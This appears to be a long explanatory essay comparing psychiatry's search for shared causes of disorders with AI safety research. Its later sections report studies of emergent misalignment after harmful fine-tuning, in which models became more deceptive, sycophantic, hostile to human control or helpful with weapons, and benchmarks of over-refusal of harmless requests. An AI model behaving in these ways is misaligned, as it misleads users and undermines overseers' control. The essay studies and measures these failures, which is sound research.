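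Some causes were nonetheless specific to one diagnosis. Genes for enzymes that break down alcohol affected alcohol-use disorder far more than the shared substance-use factor would predict, and genes for nicotine receptors did the same for nicotine dependence. A study of the shared factor alone would have missed both, even though they are among the easiest of these findings to explain biologically.

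The five factors also correlate with one another, which suggests a single general factor above them. A model with such a factor fitted almost as well as the five factors alone, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.959 compared with 0.971, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the general factor was largely the same as the internalizing factor, which had a weight of 0.95 on it. Only about 10% of the internalizing factor's genetic variance was separate from the general factor. The other four factors had weights between 0.50 and 0.63.

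The general factor also did worse than the five-factor model at the level of individual genes. Effects clearly departed from the pattern it predicted at 117 places in the genome, compared with 33 for the five-factor model. One region on chromosome 11 was linked to eight of the 14 disorders but had no detectable effect on the factor for autism and attention-deficit disorder. A cause can therefore affect many disorders without affecting all of them, and a single overall score would describe such a cause wrongly.

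*Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders* reports that a similar five-factor model fitted 13 disorders (CFI 0.97). Only three of the disorders had new data, so the result is more a check of the model's stability than an independent replication. Almost all the evidence on the factors comes from people of European-like ancestry.

The results also depend on who counts as a case. The genetic correlation between depression and schizophrenia was 0.22 in people of European-like ancestry and 0.45 in people of East Asian-like ancestry. The higher figure came from a single group of patients with severe, recurrent depression, recruited by the CONVERGE study. Even within one ancestry group, the genetic correlation between depression in one study and depression in another was only 0.76. For schizophrenia the figure was 0.95, so some diagnoses are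 more consistent across studies than others.

Grotzinger and colleagues adopted only breadth from the three choices that RDoC combines. They studied many disorders at once, but kept the existing diagnoses and their cut-offs for nearly all of them. They did not measure any process in patients' brains, although they checked which brain cells use the genes they found. Genes for the schizophrenia-bipolar factor were especially active in excitatory neurons, and those for the internalizing factor in oligodendrocytes, which insulate nerve fibres. These findings are clues to a mechanism. The study also shows that categories can reveal shared causes if researchers collect enough cases and analyse the categories together.

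### The p factor

Outside genetics, the best-known candidate for a shared cause is the p factor, which Caspi and colleagues proposed in *The p Factor* (2014). They analysed 20 years of psychiatric symptoms, from adolescence to midlife, in the Dunedin study, which has followed a group of New Zealanders since birth. Three factors described the disorders well: internalizing problems such as depression, externalizing problems such as substance dependence and antisocial behaviour, and disordered thought. But these factors correlated at roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so the researchers added a general factor. They named it p after g, the factor psychologists use to summarise the tendency of people who do well on one kind of cognitive test to do well on others.

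Critics suspected that p was a product of the statistical model. The 2014 analysis used a bifactor model, in which each disorder depends on both p and a narrower factor unrelated to p. Such models tend to fit data too easily. In response, Caspi, Houts and colleagues fitted several models to the symptoms of 2,066 eighteen-year-old twins from England and Wales in *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* (2023). Whichever model they used, the twins ranked in nearly the same order on p, and p had similar associations with childhood maltreatment, family history and other risk factors.

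This deals with the complaint about the bifactor model but doesn't identify the cause. Caspi and colleagues acknowledge that "factor analysis will not tell us what p is". The correlations might come from one cause or several, and p could even be a shared consequence of the disorders. *Defining the p-factor* (Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro, 2023) lists five theories of what p represents: a tendency to negative emotion, impulsive reactions to emotion, disordered thinking, low cognitive functioning, and impairment in daily life, which could easily be a result of mental disorder.

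The stronger argument for a transdiagnostic approach comes from studies that measured more disorders. Psychologists used to treat poor self-control as the main cause of externalizing problems, and many linked inflammation to depression. Caspi and colleagues report that both now appear to be associated with a much wider range of disorders. A study that compares depressed patients only with healthy people can find raised inflammation, but it can't show that the inflammation is specific to depression. Similarly, an AI researcher who studied only sycophancy couldn't show that any cause they found was specific to sycophancy.

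### Tasks that work on groups but not on individuals

Many researchers took their measures of RDoC's constructs from experimental psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears. They are slower when the word names a different colour, and the delay is supposed to measure how well they control their attention. The effect is among the most dependable in psychology. In one large project, every laboratory that tried to reproduce it succeeded.

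The task may still not be able to tell people apart. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students seven well-known tasks twice, about three weeks apart. They calculated each score's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between people. Two groups did the first three tasks in the table and an impulsivity questionnaire.

| Measure | First group | Second group |
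|---|---|---|
| Stroop delay | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Flanker delay (ignoring arrows that point the wrong way) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Stop-signal time (cancelling a response already under way) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Impulsivity questionnaire, five scales | 0.70–0.87 | 0.73–0.89 |

The most extreme result came from a task with large letters made of small ones. People identified the large letters faster than the small ones by a similar amount in every session, but the reliability of that difference was zero.

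Hedge and colleagues explain that an experiment gives the clearest result when everyone shows the same effect, so the tasks that became popular are those on which people differ little, which makes them poorly suited to studying individual differences. Even a small amount of noise then changes how people rank. Subtracting one reaction time from another makes the ranking less reliable still, because it removes each person's general speed, which is stable, and keeps the noise of both measurements. In the first group, the two reaction times used to calculate the flanker delay had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.40.

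Charles Spearman worked out the effect on correlations more than a century ago:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose the abilities behind the flanker and stop-signal tasks truly correlate at 0.50. The tasks' reliabilities in the first group were 0.40 and 0.36, so the observed correlation would be about 0.19 (0.50 times the square root of 0.40 × 0.36). By the sample-size formula used for the benchmarks, detecting a correlation of 0.50 with 80% power at the 1% level takes 42 people, but detecting 0.19 takes 320. A researcher who tested 42 people would probably conclude that the two abilities were unrelated.

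Hedge and colleagues applied the formula in reverse to their own data to estimate the true correlations. The correlation between the stop-signal task and another test of withholding a response rose from 0.52 to 0.90, which suggests the two measure almost the same thing. Several other correlations stayed weak or became more strongly negative. If a single ability to control responses lay behind all these tasks, as many psychologists have assumed, correcting for noise should have revealed it. The corrected figures are rough, though, because the formula magnifies chance errors along with real correlations.

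Better tasks can solve much of the problem. According to *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, redesigned versions of the flanker and Stroop tasks gave reliable scores for individuals in fewer than 100 trials. The original tasks failed because they weren't designed to rank people. Similarly, an AI benchmark can't reliably rank models if nearly all of them score alike.

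### Small correlations with the brain

Brain scans have a different problem, which is that brain measures correlate only weakly with psychiatric symptoms and other characteristics. More reliable measurement would only partly fix this. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens et al., 2022) used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. Its main analysis, of 3,928 children, correlated cognitive ability, psychiatric symptoms and other characteristics with the thickness of the cortex and with how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together at rest. The median correlation was 0.01 in size. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that was replicated in a second sample was 0.16.

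Typical studies were far too small to find such effects. The median study in one public archive scanned 23 people. With 25 people, chance alone can move a correlation up or down by as much as 0.52, so two research groups can reach opposite conclusions. In samples of fewer than 500, only about 5% of associations replicated. Detecting the largest 1% of effects with 80% power, after correcting for the many tests, would take about 9,500 people.

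Unreliable measurement explains little of why these correlations are so small. Cortical thickness measures have a reliability above 0.96, and their correlations were tiny too. In these children, resting activity had a reliability of 0.48 and the symptom questionnaire had 0.94, so by Spearman's formula, perfect measurement would raise a correlation of 0.06 to only about 0.09.

The required sample size depends on the method. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argue that models which combine many brain measures can replicate with far fewer people. In *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) question how such replication rates are estimated. Marek and colleagues restrict their conclusion to studies that correlate ordinary differences between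 people. They note that effects are larger in studies of brain injuries, experimental interventions or repeated measurements of the same person. The disappointing record is therefore a reason to doubt one way of looking for mechanisms, and the alternatives include experimental interventions, which best establish causes.

### Does RDoC's own structure fit the data?

In *Mapping Research Domain Criteria using a transdiagnostic mini-RDoC assessment in mental disorders*, Förstner, Tschorn and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's scores fall into groups that match RDoC's domains. They had 29 scores from 1,431 patients and healthy volunteers in eight German research projects. Experts had already assigned the scores to four domains: negative valence, positive valence, cognition and social processes. The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a grouping specified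 in advance reproduces the observed correlations between scores.

The planned model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.77, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. It still fitted better than a model with one general factor or one with four unrelated factors. Förstner and colleagues then dropped 12 scores that were only weakly related to their assigned domains, restored parts of some of them in a different form, and moved two other scores to new domains. For example, the experts had placed anhedonia under negative valence, as a response to loss, and the revised model placed it under positive valence. These changes raised the CFI to 0.93. But the researchers revised and tested the model on data from the same people, and they acknowledge that this biased the result and that the test needs to be repeated on new data.

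Three of the revised domains were also hard to tell apart. Positive valence, negative valence and social processes correlated with one another at between 0.76 and 0.89, ignoring sign, while cognition correlated with each of them at only about 0.2. This could mean that emotion and social life depend on a common process. A simpler explanation is that nine of the 12 scores behind those three domains came from a single symptom checklist, whereas the cognitive scores came from timed tests. People who tick "severe" for one item may be inclined to do so for the next.

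In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, Quah and colleagues (2025) used 84 brain activation maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants to test whether psychological tasks from the same RDoC domain activate similar brain regions. RDoC's domains fitted less well than a bifactor model derived from the data, which had a general factor for all tasks and split the cognitive domain. Bifactor models tend to fit too easily, but the researchers also checked theirs on maps they had held back. The study is evidence about whether RDoC's domains match the organisation of the brain, but because it compares tasks and not people, it cannot show which differences between people cause illness.

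### Correlations without a common cause

Even a perfect fit would have left the main question open, because several quite different processes can produce the same correlations.

Denny Borsboom argues in *A network theory of mental disorders* (2017) that symptoms cause one another. Someone who sleeps badly is tired the next day, makes mistakes at work, worries about them, and sleeps badly again. If the links are strong enough, the symptoms can sustain one another long after the original trigger has gone. On this view, depression is the name for the whole cycle, which doesn't need an underlying illness to cause it.

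In related work on intelligence, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) simulated children whose mental abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow (*A dynamical model of general intelligence*). For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, and reading improves vocabulary. By adulthood all the abilities correlate positively and factor analysis yields a general factor, g, although the simulation contains no general ability. The same explanation might apply to p, which was named after g.

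The tests themselves can also create correlations. Montero-Espinoza argues that overlapping checklists are the best explanation for the high rate of multiple diagnoses. Two AI benchmarks that reuse the same prompts would have the same overlap problem. Test designers can remove correlations too. Montero-Espinoza describes a set of anhedonia scales whose creators deliberately left out the kind of anhedonia they associated with depression.

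These explanations can account equally well for the same correlations, for example if poor sleep, low mood and worry each correlated at exactly 0.50 with the other two.

- With a common cause, each problem is 0.707 × p + other influences. The correlation between any two is 0.707 × 0.707, or 0.50.
- With mutual reinforcement, each person has three unrelated vulnerabilities, one for each problem and all with the same variance. Poor sleep settles at its own vulnerability + 0.2 × (low mood + worry), and the other two follow the same rule. Solving the three equations gives poor sleep = 1.11 × its own vulnerability + 0.28 × the sum of the other two. Every pair again correlates at 0.50.
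- With shared content, each problem has a questionnaire of ten unrelated questions that vary equally, and the same five questions appear on all three. Half of each total is common to all of them, so the totals correlate at 0.50.

Factor analysis finds the same thing in all three cases, a single factor with weights of 0.71. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, however large the sample. An intervention would:

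| Intervention | Common cause | Mutual reinforcement | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the shared questions | No shared questions to delete | No shared questions to delete | Correlations fall to zero |
| Improve sleep alone by one standard deviation | Mood and worry do not change | Mood and worry each improve by 0.25 standard deviations | Answers to the mood and worry questions that are not shared do not change |
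| Reduce the common cause | All three problems improve | No such cause exists | No such cause exists |

Another test would be to hold everyone's sleep at the same level. Mood and worry would still correlate at 0.50 if they had a common cause, but at 0.38 if the problems reinforced one another. Selecting people who happen to sleep equally well would not distinguish the two explanations, because the correlation would fall to 0.33 in both cases.

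Genetic overlap does not prove a shared cause either. If poor sleep causes low mood, a gene variant that directly affects only sleep will also raise the risk of depression, and it will appear in a genetic study as shared by both. Some of the overlap that Grotzinger and colleagues found could have arisen this way.

Real treatments are rarely as precise as the ones in the table. In *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*, Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues (2017) gave online therapy for insomnia to about half of 3,755 students who slept badly. The treated students slept considerably better, and their paranoia and hallucinations declined slightly, as the network theory would predict. But the therapy also taught ways to deal with worry, so it may have acted on the other problems directly. Also, if problems reinforced one another mainly in childhood, treating one of them in an adult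 might not improve the rest, which would look like evidence for a common cause. Researchers can intervene much more precisely on an AI model than on a patient.

Several explanations can hold at once. Shared genes might make someone prone to both insomnia and low mood, the two might then worsen each other, and a questionnaire might count the insomnia twice.

### The case for RDoC

RDoC's leaders can fairly reply that some of these tests did not examine what RDoC proposed. Förstner and colleagues covered four of the six domains, almost entirely through questionnaires and simple cognitive tests, with no brain measures. Their study therefore could not test whether RDoC connects different kinds of evidence, as it was meant to. The unreliable tasks were also older than RDoC, and small samples are just as damaging to brain-scan studies that compare diagnoses.

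RDoC's leaders have also changed their emphasis. In 2010 Insel and colleagues described mental illnesses as "brain disorders" and made brain circuits RDoC's primary focus. *RDoC more than a decade later* points out that the 2022 paper by Morris and colleagues drops both claims and gives development and the environment the same importance as the domains and the units of analysis. Morris and colleagues also worry that researchers rely too heavily on the grid of constructs, and that the grid could become another rigid system like the one RDoC was meant to escape. They now present its contents as examples and say that the constructs do not necessarily define valid clinical conditions.

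These changes make RDoC more reasonable but also harder to test. If the constructs are only examples, a poor fit to the data counts against those examples but not against the framework. The framework then becomes advice about how to do research, which should be judged by whether researchers who follow it find causes that others miss. By that standard, psychiatry's record favours studying many disorders together, but it gives much less support to the idea that researchers find shared causes sooner by measuring mechanisms.

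## Do different AI failures rise and fall together?

Different AI failures do rise and fall together, but which ones do so depends on what researchers compare. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared finished models with one another and found that no single factor could account for their scores on eight safety benchmarks. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after harmful training and found that eight kinds of misbehaviour mostly increased together.

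The two results are compatible, because models could differ from one another in several unrelated ways and still all get worse in the same way when trained on bad examples. But neither study has clearly found a shared cause. The factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found match the methods used to score the benchmarks, and the pattern that Domingues and colleagues found may mostly reflect how easily training changes each model.

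### Three factors across finished models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses to eight benchmarks from up to 192 models and fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to each benchmark. Exam designers use IRT to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the candidate is a language model, and the probability that it gives the response the benchmark rewards is

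P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level on the trait, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model with θ equal to b has a 50% chance of giving the rewarded response. Discrimination sets how quickly that chance changes as θ moves away from b. With b = 1 and a = 2, a model at θ = 0 has a 12% chance and a model at θ = 2 has an 88% chance. With a = 0.5 the chances are 38% and 62%, so a single response reveals much less about the model. A simple percentage counts every prompt equally, although discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

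This gave each model one θ per benchmark. The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every prompt. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

The exact number of factors is uncertain. One standard check, which keeps a factor only if it explains more than the corresponding factor in random data, supported three factors in one version and two in another. When the researchers fitted all the prompts at once, the two-factor model scored best on the criterion with the heaviest penalty for extra parameters. Every check rejected a single factor, so they firmly conclude that there are at least two.

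| Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model trained as a judge | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
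| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Trained classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Trained measure of similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |

Refusal strictness is the easiest factor to interpret. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89) and badly on OR-Bench-Hard (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). As in the earlier example of eagerness to comply, one tendency underlies two opposite failures, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

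Averaging the scores hides this. When the researchers averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores as published, the model ranking from 25 well-chosen prompts had a correlation of only 0.79 with the ranking on the average. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the correlation to 0.96, because the three scores no longer cancelled one another out.

The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors were almost uncorrelated (0.01). This counts against a strong common cause of harmful compliance and false answers, such as the deference in the earlier toy example, which would have produced a correlation of 0.30 between jailbreaks and hallucination. But it is only weak evidence against deference in particular, because none of the eight benchmarks tests sycophancy, and each prompt got a single response, so no model faced repeated pressure from a user.

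### Failures or scoring methods?

The factors in the table could reflect how the benchmarks are scored rather than what they test. Five of the benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, yet they are spread over all three factors. Scoring method matches the factors more closely. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use a language model as the judge, both on the contextual-harm factor use string matching, and both on the truthfulness factor use some other trained scorer.

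A scoring method can create a factor by itself, like the over-strict judge described earlier. String matching checks for set phrases, so models that habitually refuse in unusual words would score badly on both benchmarks that use it.

The match is exact, out of 210 possible ways to sort eight benchmarks into a group of four and two pairs. But nobody proposed these three groups of scorers in advance, and they are partly a matter of choice. SORRY-Bench's judge is a specially trained model, and the Do-Not-Answer classifier has little in common with TruthfulQA's scorer, which compares responses with reference answers. If these counted as separate methods, the match would be much less neat.

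This objection probably does not undermine refusal strictness. A judge that mistook cautious answers for refusals could raise a cautious model's score on HarmBench and lower it on OR-Bench-Hard, but refusals are usually easy to recognise, so such errors seem unlikely to produce correlations near −0.7. Contextual harm is the most doubtful factor. It rests on two benchmarks that correlate at 0.58, and the factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the two as separate factors because AdvBench and Health-ORSC do not show the same trade-off with over-refusal, but a difference in scoring might also explain that.

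Researchers could easily test this by running HarmBench's judge on the saved AdvBench responses. If AdvBench then moved to the refusal factor, string matching would largely explain the contextual-harm factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarise patterns in the scores and may not describe validated constructs.

### One component across 104 fine-tunes

A fine-tune is a copy of a model trained further on a particular dataset. Researchers found that a fine-tune trained only on insecure code could recommend violence in answer to unrelated questions. They call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad examples. Such experiments offer a more direct way to look for shared causes, because researchers change the model themselves and then see which failures follow.

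Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure the effect. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, such as bad medical advice, insecure code and sycophantic answers, producing 104 fine-tuned models. They tested each one for hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, dangerous content, abusive content, hostility to human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They left out test prompts on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice was not scored on whether it gave more of it.

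For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's deception rate rose from 60% to 80%, its shift would be 0.5, because the rise covered half of the 40 percentage points remaining to 100%.

Fine-tuning can change a model even when the data are harmless, so the researchers also trained control models. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the control data paired the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. The average shift was 0.233 after the harmful training and −0.023 in the controls, so the bad answers caused most of the change. One control, trained on secure code, did shift by 0.275, but it was also the only one that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart.

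The researchers then used principal component analysis, which replaces the eight shifts with eight scores called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the shifts, and the first captures as much of their variance as any single score can. In EMERGE, the first component explained 77.5% of the variance and had positive weights on all eight behaviours. The second explained 9.8% and mostly represented deception.

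Effective dimensionality expresses the same result as a number of dimensions:

(sum of the component variances)² / (sum of their squares)

Eight standardised scores have a total variance of 8. If the scores were uncorrelated, every component would have a variance of 1 and the formula would give 64/8 = 8. If they were perfectly correlated, one component would have all the variance and the formula would give 64/64 = 1. EMERGE's first component has a variance of 6.2, which contributes 38.4 to the denominator, and the other seven together add less than 1, so the result is 1.63. When the researchers shuffled the data to break any link between behaviours, the result was 7.38.

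### What could the common component be?

Harmful training may strengthen a general disposition to misbehave. Some researchers think it strengthens a misaligned "persona" inside the model, an idea that can be tested by measuring the model's activations. But another explanation fits the figures equally well. Some models may change more than others, whatever they are trained on.

The eight models' average shifts differed greatly. Ministral-3-14B's was 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.001. The models ranked similarly from one dataset to the next, with an average correlation of 0.80. Before looking for components, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average but not each model's, which removed differences between datasets and kept differences between models.

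A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that

shift = the model's susceptibility × the dataset's push on that behaviour

and that the pushes on different behaviours are unrelated, so a dataset that strongly promotes deception is no more likely than any other to promote sycophancy strongly. Let the pushes vary from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 0.59 times their mean. After subtracting the dataset averages, any two behaviours correlate at 1/(1 + 0.59²), or 0.74. The first component then explains 77% of the variance, and the effective dimensionality is 1.65. These are almost exactly EMERGE's figures, although the only thing the behaviours share in this example is the model's susceptibility.

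Susceptibility is a shared cause only in a limited sense, because it explains how much a model changes in training but not why an ordinary model misbehaves. It may even be an artifact of the training method, which modifies only part of a network. Domingues and colleagues suggest this may be one reason for Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result, since the method adjusted attention in only 16 of that model's 64 layers. The controls don't settle the matter either, because good answers give a well-behaved model little to learn, so even a very susceptible model would hardly change.

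A better test would be to also subtract each model's average, then check whether a dataset that makes a particular model unusually deceptive also makes it unusually sycophantic. But with one training run per combination of model and dataset, the remaining differences would be noisy.

Loss of capability is a less likely explanation. A model that loses capability gives more wrong answers, which would raise its scores for hallucination and sycophancy. But for the four behaviours with a correct answer, the correlation between the shift and the change in capability was never stronger than −0.27. Ministral-3-14B is a partial exception, since it lost 6.7 percentage points of capability and had the largest shift.

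The shared judges are harder to rule out as an explanation. The same two language models scored all eight behaviours, so if harmful training made answers blunter in style and the judges marked down bluntness, all the scores would worsen together. The judges ranked the eight models identically, but they could share a bias. Their agreement with a human annotator was moderate on average (kappa about 0.6) and poor for deception (0.44 and 0.36).

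The clearest evidence of multifinality in EMERGE comes from individual datasets. Training on sycophantic answers produced an average shift of 0.33 in the other measurable behaviours, and training on hallucinated answers produced one of 0.31. EMERGE can't show whether sycophancy training increases hallucination, because the sycophancy data covered so many subjects that only 28 of the 400 hallucination prompts remained, too few for a reliable rate.

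### Equal overall rates, different failures

Most studies of emergent misalignment give each fine-tuned model a single score, based on how many of its answers to a few open questions a judge considers misaligned. Domingues and colleagues compared the usual eight-question test with their own measurements. The test's score tracked the overall size of the change in behaviour well (correlation 0.84) but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed.

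In 68% of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the eight questions, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on EMERGE's scale. The largest difference in each pair had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 between two measurements of the same fine-tune on different samples of prompts. Deception was the behaviour that differed most in 63% of the pairs with a difference above 0.20.

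Some of this is probably a floor effect. A quarter of the pairs had identical scores, and many of these were probably zeros. Models fine-tuned on insecure code and on one set of wrong mathematics answers both averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, yet the code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the mathematics raised deception by 0.31. The profiles were much more alike among the highest-scoring fine-tunes, which scored between 0.45 and 0.48.

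A single component can explain 77.5% of the variance even though profiles differ this much, partly because the component analysis removed the differences between datasets while the comparison of pairs kept them. Those differences matter when looking for causes, because if bad code and bad mathematics lead to different failures, "emergent misalignment", like "depression", may be a label for several processes.

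### Differences between models and changes within them

People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they are more skilled. But anyone who tries to type faster than usual makes more mistakes. So the correlation between speed and errors is negative across typists and positive within each typist.

Something similar may happen with deception and sycophancy. Domingues and colleagues published the failure rates their eight models had before any harmful training, and those rates give the following correlations.

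| | Sycophancy | Discrimination | Dangerous content | CBRN weapons | Hostility to human control | Deception | Abusive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.80 | −0.48 | −0.27 |
| Sycophancy | | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.87 | −0.55 |
| Discrimination | | | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.91 | −0.62 |
| Dangerous content | | | | 0.88 | 0.47 | −0.76 | −0.32 |
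| CBRN weapons | | | | | 0.45 | −0.51 | −0.25 |
| Hostility to human control | | | | | | −0.59 | −0.23 |
| Deception | | | | | | | 0.69 |

Six of the failures correlate positively with one another. Deception and abusive content correlate positively with each other and negatively with those six. For example, the more sycophantic of these models tended to be less deceptive, with a correlation of −0.87.

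Deception and sycophancy were positively correlated after harmful training, although a researcher who saw only the original models would conclude that they were opposites. Both behaviours have positive weights on EMERGE's first component, and the models' average shifts in the two correlate at 0.45. Adding each model's average changes to its original rates gives a correlation of about 0.38 between deception and sycophancy in the trained models. A researcher who saw only those models might look for a common cause.

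The deception test may explain the negative correlation. Its prompts pressure the model to deny something it has been told is true. A model that follows instructions closely might comply and also be good at correcting users' mistakes, which would make it look deceptive but not sycophantic. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, had the highest rates of deception and the lowest rates of sycophancy.

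Eight models are too few to establish any of this. If deception and sycophancy were unrelated, a correlation as strong as −0.87 would arise by chance in about one in 200 samples of eight models. But the table has 28 pairs, and correcting for that raises the probability to about 13%. None of the 28 correlations passes the usual 5% threshold after correction, though the one between deception and discrimination comes very close. Without this correction, the 95% confidence interval for deception and sycophancy runs from −0.44 to −0.98.

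The models are not independent either, since three are versions of Gemma and three are versions of Qwen. The negative correlation between deception and sycophancy comes from the two newest models at one extreme and the two Gemma 3 models at the other. Among the remaining four models, the correlation is slightly positive. Removing Gemma-4-31B alone shrinks the correlation between abusive content and discrimination from −0.62 to −0.13. Seven of the eight models had a rate of 0.1% or less for hostility to human control, so the correlations in that column are almost meaningless.

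Small samples also make scores look more closely related than they are, which lowers their effective dimensionality. Eight unrelated scores would have an effective dimensionality of about 4 on the table's eight models and about 7.4 on EMERGE's 104 fine-tunes. The table's value of 2.0 is therefore much weaker evidence for a common dimension than EMERGE's 1.63.

Failures can also occur together in a single response. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a language model rate 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, untruthfulness and compliance with the request. Each pair of ratings had a correlation between 0.32 and 0.40, so a response that flattered the user was also more likely to contain falsehoods. But the model gave all three ratings in a single step, and 94% of the responses got the best possible rating for truthfulness.

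The sample also mixed models, prompts and instructions. In some conditions Keough told the model not to agree with false premises, which cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16 on a five-point scale. That instruction probably reduces falsehoods too, so it could create some of the correlation by itself. To learn how failures vary within one model, a researcher would need to compare its responses to the same prompt under the same instructions.

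### General capability as a confound

A more capable model knows more facts, so it should hallucinate less, and it may also notice more of its users' mistakes. Hallucination and sycophancy could rise and fall together across models simply because some models are less capable. If capability correlated at −0.6 with each failure, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.36 between them. Capability would have to correlate at about −0.92 with both to account for the full 0.84 correlation in the table.

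Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to study systematically how closely safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. They scored the general capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, which explained about 71% of the variance, and then correlated this score with safety benchmarks. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Developers could therefore "safetywash" by presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

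The figure of one half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues counted Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, as a test of alignment. People naturally prefer competent answers, and Arena scores had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. A year later, *PropensityBench* (2025) used the Arena rating as its measure of capability and found that it had a correlation of only about 0.10 with how safely models behaved as agents.

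The relationship also changes with the sample of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and scores on a misalignment test was −0.45 in the first 21 models, 0.07 in 19 newer models, and −0.16 in all 40. Among models from the same developer, correlations varied in sign and averaged near zero. A correction for capability based on one generation of models may therefore be wrong for the next.

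Developers made a larger difference. After *Safety, or Just Capability?* adjusted for capability, the developer still accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in safety ranks on the misalignment test and 57% on a jailbreak test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family, so a factor such as refusal strictness may partly reflect a few companies' policies, and 134 models provide less independent evidence than 134 unrelated models would.

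Adjusting for capability can hide a shared cause of failures. If models hallucinate less and resist users' mistakes better because they know more, then knowledge is the shared cause. The adjustment makes sense only for finding out whether the failures share anything else.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) also found, in a study of 56 benchmarks, that capability benchmarks claiming to measure the same concept ranked models consistently, while safety benchmarks claiming to do so did not. A single safety concept may cover several different properties, so the study does not attribute the disagreement to poorly constructed benchmarks.

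EMERGE's sycophancy score, for example, combines three tests whose results shifted by different amounts after harmful training. The average shift was 0.248 on the test of whether a model tailors its political answers to the user, 0.125 on whether it accepts a wrong answer that the user suggests, and 0.005 on whether it abandons a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" A cause that sycophancy shares with hallucination might therefore affect only one kind of sycophancy, in which case a single score would dilute the effect.

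## Can measurements inside a model reveal a cause that several failures share?

Researchers have found patterns of activity inside language models that affect several kinds of misbehaviour. Strengthening these patterns increases the misbehaviour, and removing them reduces it. This is better evidence of a shared cause than a correlation between benchmark scores.

But almost all of these experiments used models that researchers had corrupted on purpose, and separate mechanisms turned up alongside the shared ones. Internal measurements have sometimes shown warning signs while a behavioural test still read zero. In the most realistic of those cases, other behavioural tests also detected the problem.

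### Finding a direction

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word). The activations for a token at one layer, often several thousand numbers, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in this space, and points further along that direction correspond to more of the trait.

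Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated the search for these directions. Given a description of a trait such as sycophancy, the software generates prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and the model responds to both. The researchers average the model's activations over the responses that show the trait, then subtract the average over the responses that don't. Anthropic calls the resulting activation direction a persona vector.

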